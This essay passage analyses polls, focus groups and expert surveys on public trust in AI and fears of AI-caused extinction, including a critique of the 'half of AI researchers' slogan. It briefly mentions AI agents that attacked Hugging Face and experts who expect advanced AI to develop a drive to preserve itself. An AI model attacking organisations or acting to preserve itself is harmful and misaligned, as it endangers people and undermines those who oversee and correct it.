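Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but above the levels of 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Gallup asked about businesses in general, but Quinnipiac also found little trust in the leaders of AI companies.

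Polls suggest that groups who distrust AI companies worry more about AI, even though distrust might be expected to make them dismiss the companies' warnings. Young adults trust businesses least on AI, and in YouGov's 2023 polling they were also the most likely to fear that AI would end humanity. Republicans are the most trusting political group in Gallup's survey, at 35%, and by September 2026 conservatives were less worried about extinction than liberals.

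Someone who thinks companies are reckless has a good reason to expect them to build something dangerous, whatever their executives say. These comparisons draw on different polls from different years, so they cannot show that distrust causes fear. But they are evidence that distrust of companies is not the main reason people stay calm.

### Three executives and one attack

Engagious came closest to testing whom people believe. The firm held two rounds of dial-test focus groups in 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial while listening to show how they reacted to each part of a message.

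On 28 and 29 July, the firm used a script that gave warnings from Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, the firm removed the three names and described the attack on Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. The danger had sounded like guesswork in July, but now it seemed real to both conservatives and liberals.

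This suggests that an event can persuade people whom an executive can't, but the evidence is weak. Focus groups are small, and participants can influence one another. Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, and the two rounds took place more than two weeks apart, while details of the attack were still coming out.

The firm also changed other parts of the script. It replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber, which participants did not believe of themselves, with a claim that AI is dehumanising, which did much better. Some of the second script's success may therefore have had nothing to do with Hugging Face. Engagious also wrote the opposing, optimistic script and described many of its arguments as weak, so a more skilful opponent might have won back some of the audience.

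The script cited all three executives together, so no one can tell which name put the conservatives off. They may have disliked one of the executives, or they may discount warnings from anyone who sells AI. To find out, researchers could give everyone the same script but randomly attribute the warning to an executive, a professor, a former employee or a general.

A reader of Moss's study suggested instead that people mainly consider whether others like them are worried, and thought that too many of the people warning about AI were "nerdy white men". Moss replied that women should then be less worried than men, but his surveys had found women more supportive of a pause and of regulation. His reply weakens the case that sex matters in this way, but has little bearing on politics or religion. The Future of Life Institute acted on an idea similar to the reader's when it recruited evangelical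 leaders and conservative broadcasters for its 2025 statement.

Participants in the first round supported all six policies Engagious tested, including incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation", because they mistrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently. Campaigners who want one of these measures may not need to convince people that AI could cause extinction.

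### "Half of AI researchers"

Campaigners can also avoid relying on executives by citing AI researchers as a group. On 24 March 2023, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin published *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* in the *New York Times*. The three asked readers whether they would board an aeroplane if half the engineers who built it saw a 10% chance of a crash. They wrote that over 700 leading academics and company researchers had been surveyed about AI, and that half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power.

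Others shortened this to a slogan. Sundin's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* quotes versions by Harris and Max Tegmark in which half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction. Both versions leave out the loss of power.

The figure comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The organisation emailed about 4,271 researchers who had published at either of two major machine learning conferences in 2021, and 738 answered at least part of the survey, a response rate of 17%. For the main question on risk, AI Impacts told respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

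AI Impacts also asked some randomly chosen respondents a more direct question about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One version was about AI in general, and another was about people's inability to control it. The organisation repeated the survey in October 2023 with researchers who had published in six venues. It wrote to about 20,000 people, and 2,778 replied, or roughly 15%. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the results of both surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

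| Year | What researchers estimated | Answers | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Extremely bad outcome | 559 | 5% | 48% |
| 2022 | Extinction or disempowerment through loss of control | 162 | 10% | 50% |
| 2023 | Extremely bad outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| 2023 | The same, through loss of control | 661 | 10% | 51% |
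| 2023 | The same, from AI within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

A median of 5% means that when the researchers' answers are ranked, the middle one is 5%. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* warns readers not to mistake this for the share of researchers who expect disaster. Medians can also exaggerate small differences, because people like round numbers and few choose anything between 5% and 10%. In 2023, 47% of researchers gave 10% or more on one question and 51% did on another, which was enough to double the median from 5% to 10%.

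The higher median is also illogical, because extinction through loss of control is only one kind of extinction from AI and cannot be more likely than all kinds combined. Different people answered the two questions, so chance could explain the result in 2022, when the groups were small. But it recurred in 2023 with much larger groups. AI Impacts suggested that naming a cause may make the outcome easier to believe, as in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment on the invasion of Poland.

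### How well the slogan stands up

Mathias Sundin, a Swedish writer who calls himself "the Angry Optimist", made the best-known attack on the slogan. He traced it to a question about loss of control that 162 people answered, exactly half of whom (81) gave a probability of 10% or more. AI Impacts had contacted 4,271 researchers, so he calculated a response rate of 4%.

That calculation is misleading because AI Impacts put the question only to a random part of its sample, so the lack of answers from the others doesn't mean they refused. With 162 answers, the margin of error is about plus or minus eight points, which is wide but doesn't invalidate the claim. Of the 559 people who answered the main question, 48% also put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more.

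Sundin was right, however, that Harari and his co-authors implied that more than 700 people had answered the question, and that the survey covered only researchers with papers at two conferences. He also noted that the typical respondent gave an extremely good outcome a 10% probability and an extremely bad one 5%. He thought the aeroplane was a poor comparison because asking about superintelligence in 2023 was like asking the Wright brothers how safe a jumbo jet would be. Companies are much closer to building such a system now, but the researchers' figures are still guesses, whereas aircraft engineers can test a plane's wings.

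The second survey gave grounds for a stronger objection. On the main question, the share of respondents who gave 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%, in a sample almost five times as large. The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book quotes the older figure. Its page *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* is more careful than the slogan in one respect, since it attributes the 48% to "respondents" and gives the survey's own wording. But that sentence omits the lower figure that the second survey had already found.

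The slogan also leaves out other answers from the same researchers. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. When asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35% chose slower, 27% chose the current speed and 39% chose faster. Although 55% thought that concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. These researchers took the danger seriously, but most probably would not have signed a call for a pause.

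### Did the worried researchers reply more often?

Some researchers objected to the AI Impacts survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined a 2023 invitation to take part. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some made respondents assume that AI better than humans at everything would be built. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions did not explain how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face complained that AI Impacts had left out AI ethics conferences. Others pointed to its funding from groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that has made AI risk one of its main causes.

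Katja Grace, who led the surveys, replied to such criticism in October 2025. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most people would not have known that the survey asked about extinction. About 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end, so few sceptics could have quit partway through. The most convincing part of her reply is that people who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, though they had no strong motive to take part.

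That is good evidence that worried activists did not produce the result. It is also a reason to doubt the number, because people who have barely considered a question are unlikely to answer it reliably. Grace concedes that researchers' predictions are inconsistent, and that nobody knows how many were thinking of literal extinction and how many of a severe loss of power. She also mentions another research team, which showed people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower. Grace knows of only one study with this result, but it shows that a figure such as 5% may reflect little considered judgment.

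### Why experts disagree

Estimates of the danger depend on which experts one asks, so people who want to ignore it can find an expert who agrees with them. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which AI experts gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Experts on nuclear and biological risks gave 2%, and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 0.38%. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of leading figures in AI safety gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. People who devote their careers to preventing a catastrophe tend to think it likely, so this last figure is weak evidence of what AI researchers as a whole believe.

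Field tried to find out why his 111 experts disagreed. Their answers fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, without goals of its own, that people could switch off if it misbehaved. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Those who saw AI as a tool generally thought the risks were overstated and wanted human-level AI sooner.

The experts nonetheless agreed on more than their public disagreements suggest. Before reading anything, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought people generally overstate those risks. Since these figures add up to 120%, at least a fifth of the experts held both views.

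Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Only 21% of the experts he surveyed knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% believed that people could always switch off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

But the cause could run the other way, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was also weak, at −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. About 10% of the people Field contacted took part, and most of the safety researchers in his sample came from the fellowship that supported his study.

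Disagreement among experts is a poor reason for non-specialists to relax. If half of a group of experts put the risk at 10% and the other half at zero, the average is 5%, and airline passengers would not accept a 5% chance of a crash. But an expert figure can also calm people whose own estimates are higher, as may have happened in AI Impacts' experiment. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, the median American put the chance of extinction from AI at 15%, compared with a median of 5% among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed.

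According to Axios, researchers and the public interpret the same risk estimate differently. Researchers inside a company can use "a 10% risk of doom" as shorthand for not knowing what will happen. To the public, it sounds like a safety engineer reporting a fault, and people wonder why the company hasn't stopped.

### Warnings that sound like films

Campaigners often worry that the public will ridicule their warnings as science fiction. In Moss's study, only about 3% of those who disagreed with the extinction statement mentioned science fiction. More of them may have had it in mind without saying so, because the belief that an AI needs feelings to be dangerous is closer to science fiction films than to the research. One of Field's experts said the top misconception about catastrophic risk was that AI would become conscious and "try to eliminate humans like many movies".

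The focus groups show that films can also help. When Engagious told participants about Hugging Face, they brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot*, *Mission: Impossible* and episodes of *Star Trek*. The script probably encouraged these comparisons by admitting that the danger sounded like Hollywood. Engagious thought the admission gave participants a familiar reference point, and the account persuaded people despite its resemblance to films.

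The second script also acknowledged the resemblance, which the first did not. This may have stopped participants from using it as an objection, or the attack alone may explain the change in their response. Engagious cannot separate the two effects because it made both changes at once.

A familiar film can still give people the wrong idea of what to look for. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, had no robot bodies. Harari and his co-authors took their title from *The Matrix* but argued that AI could manipulate people through language alone, without needing killer robots or control of their brains.
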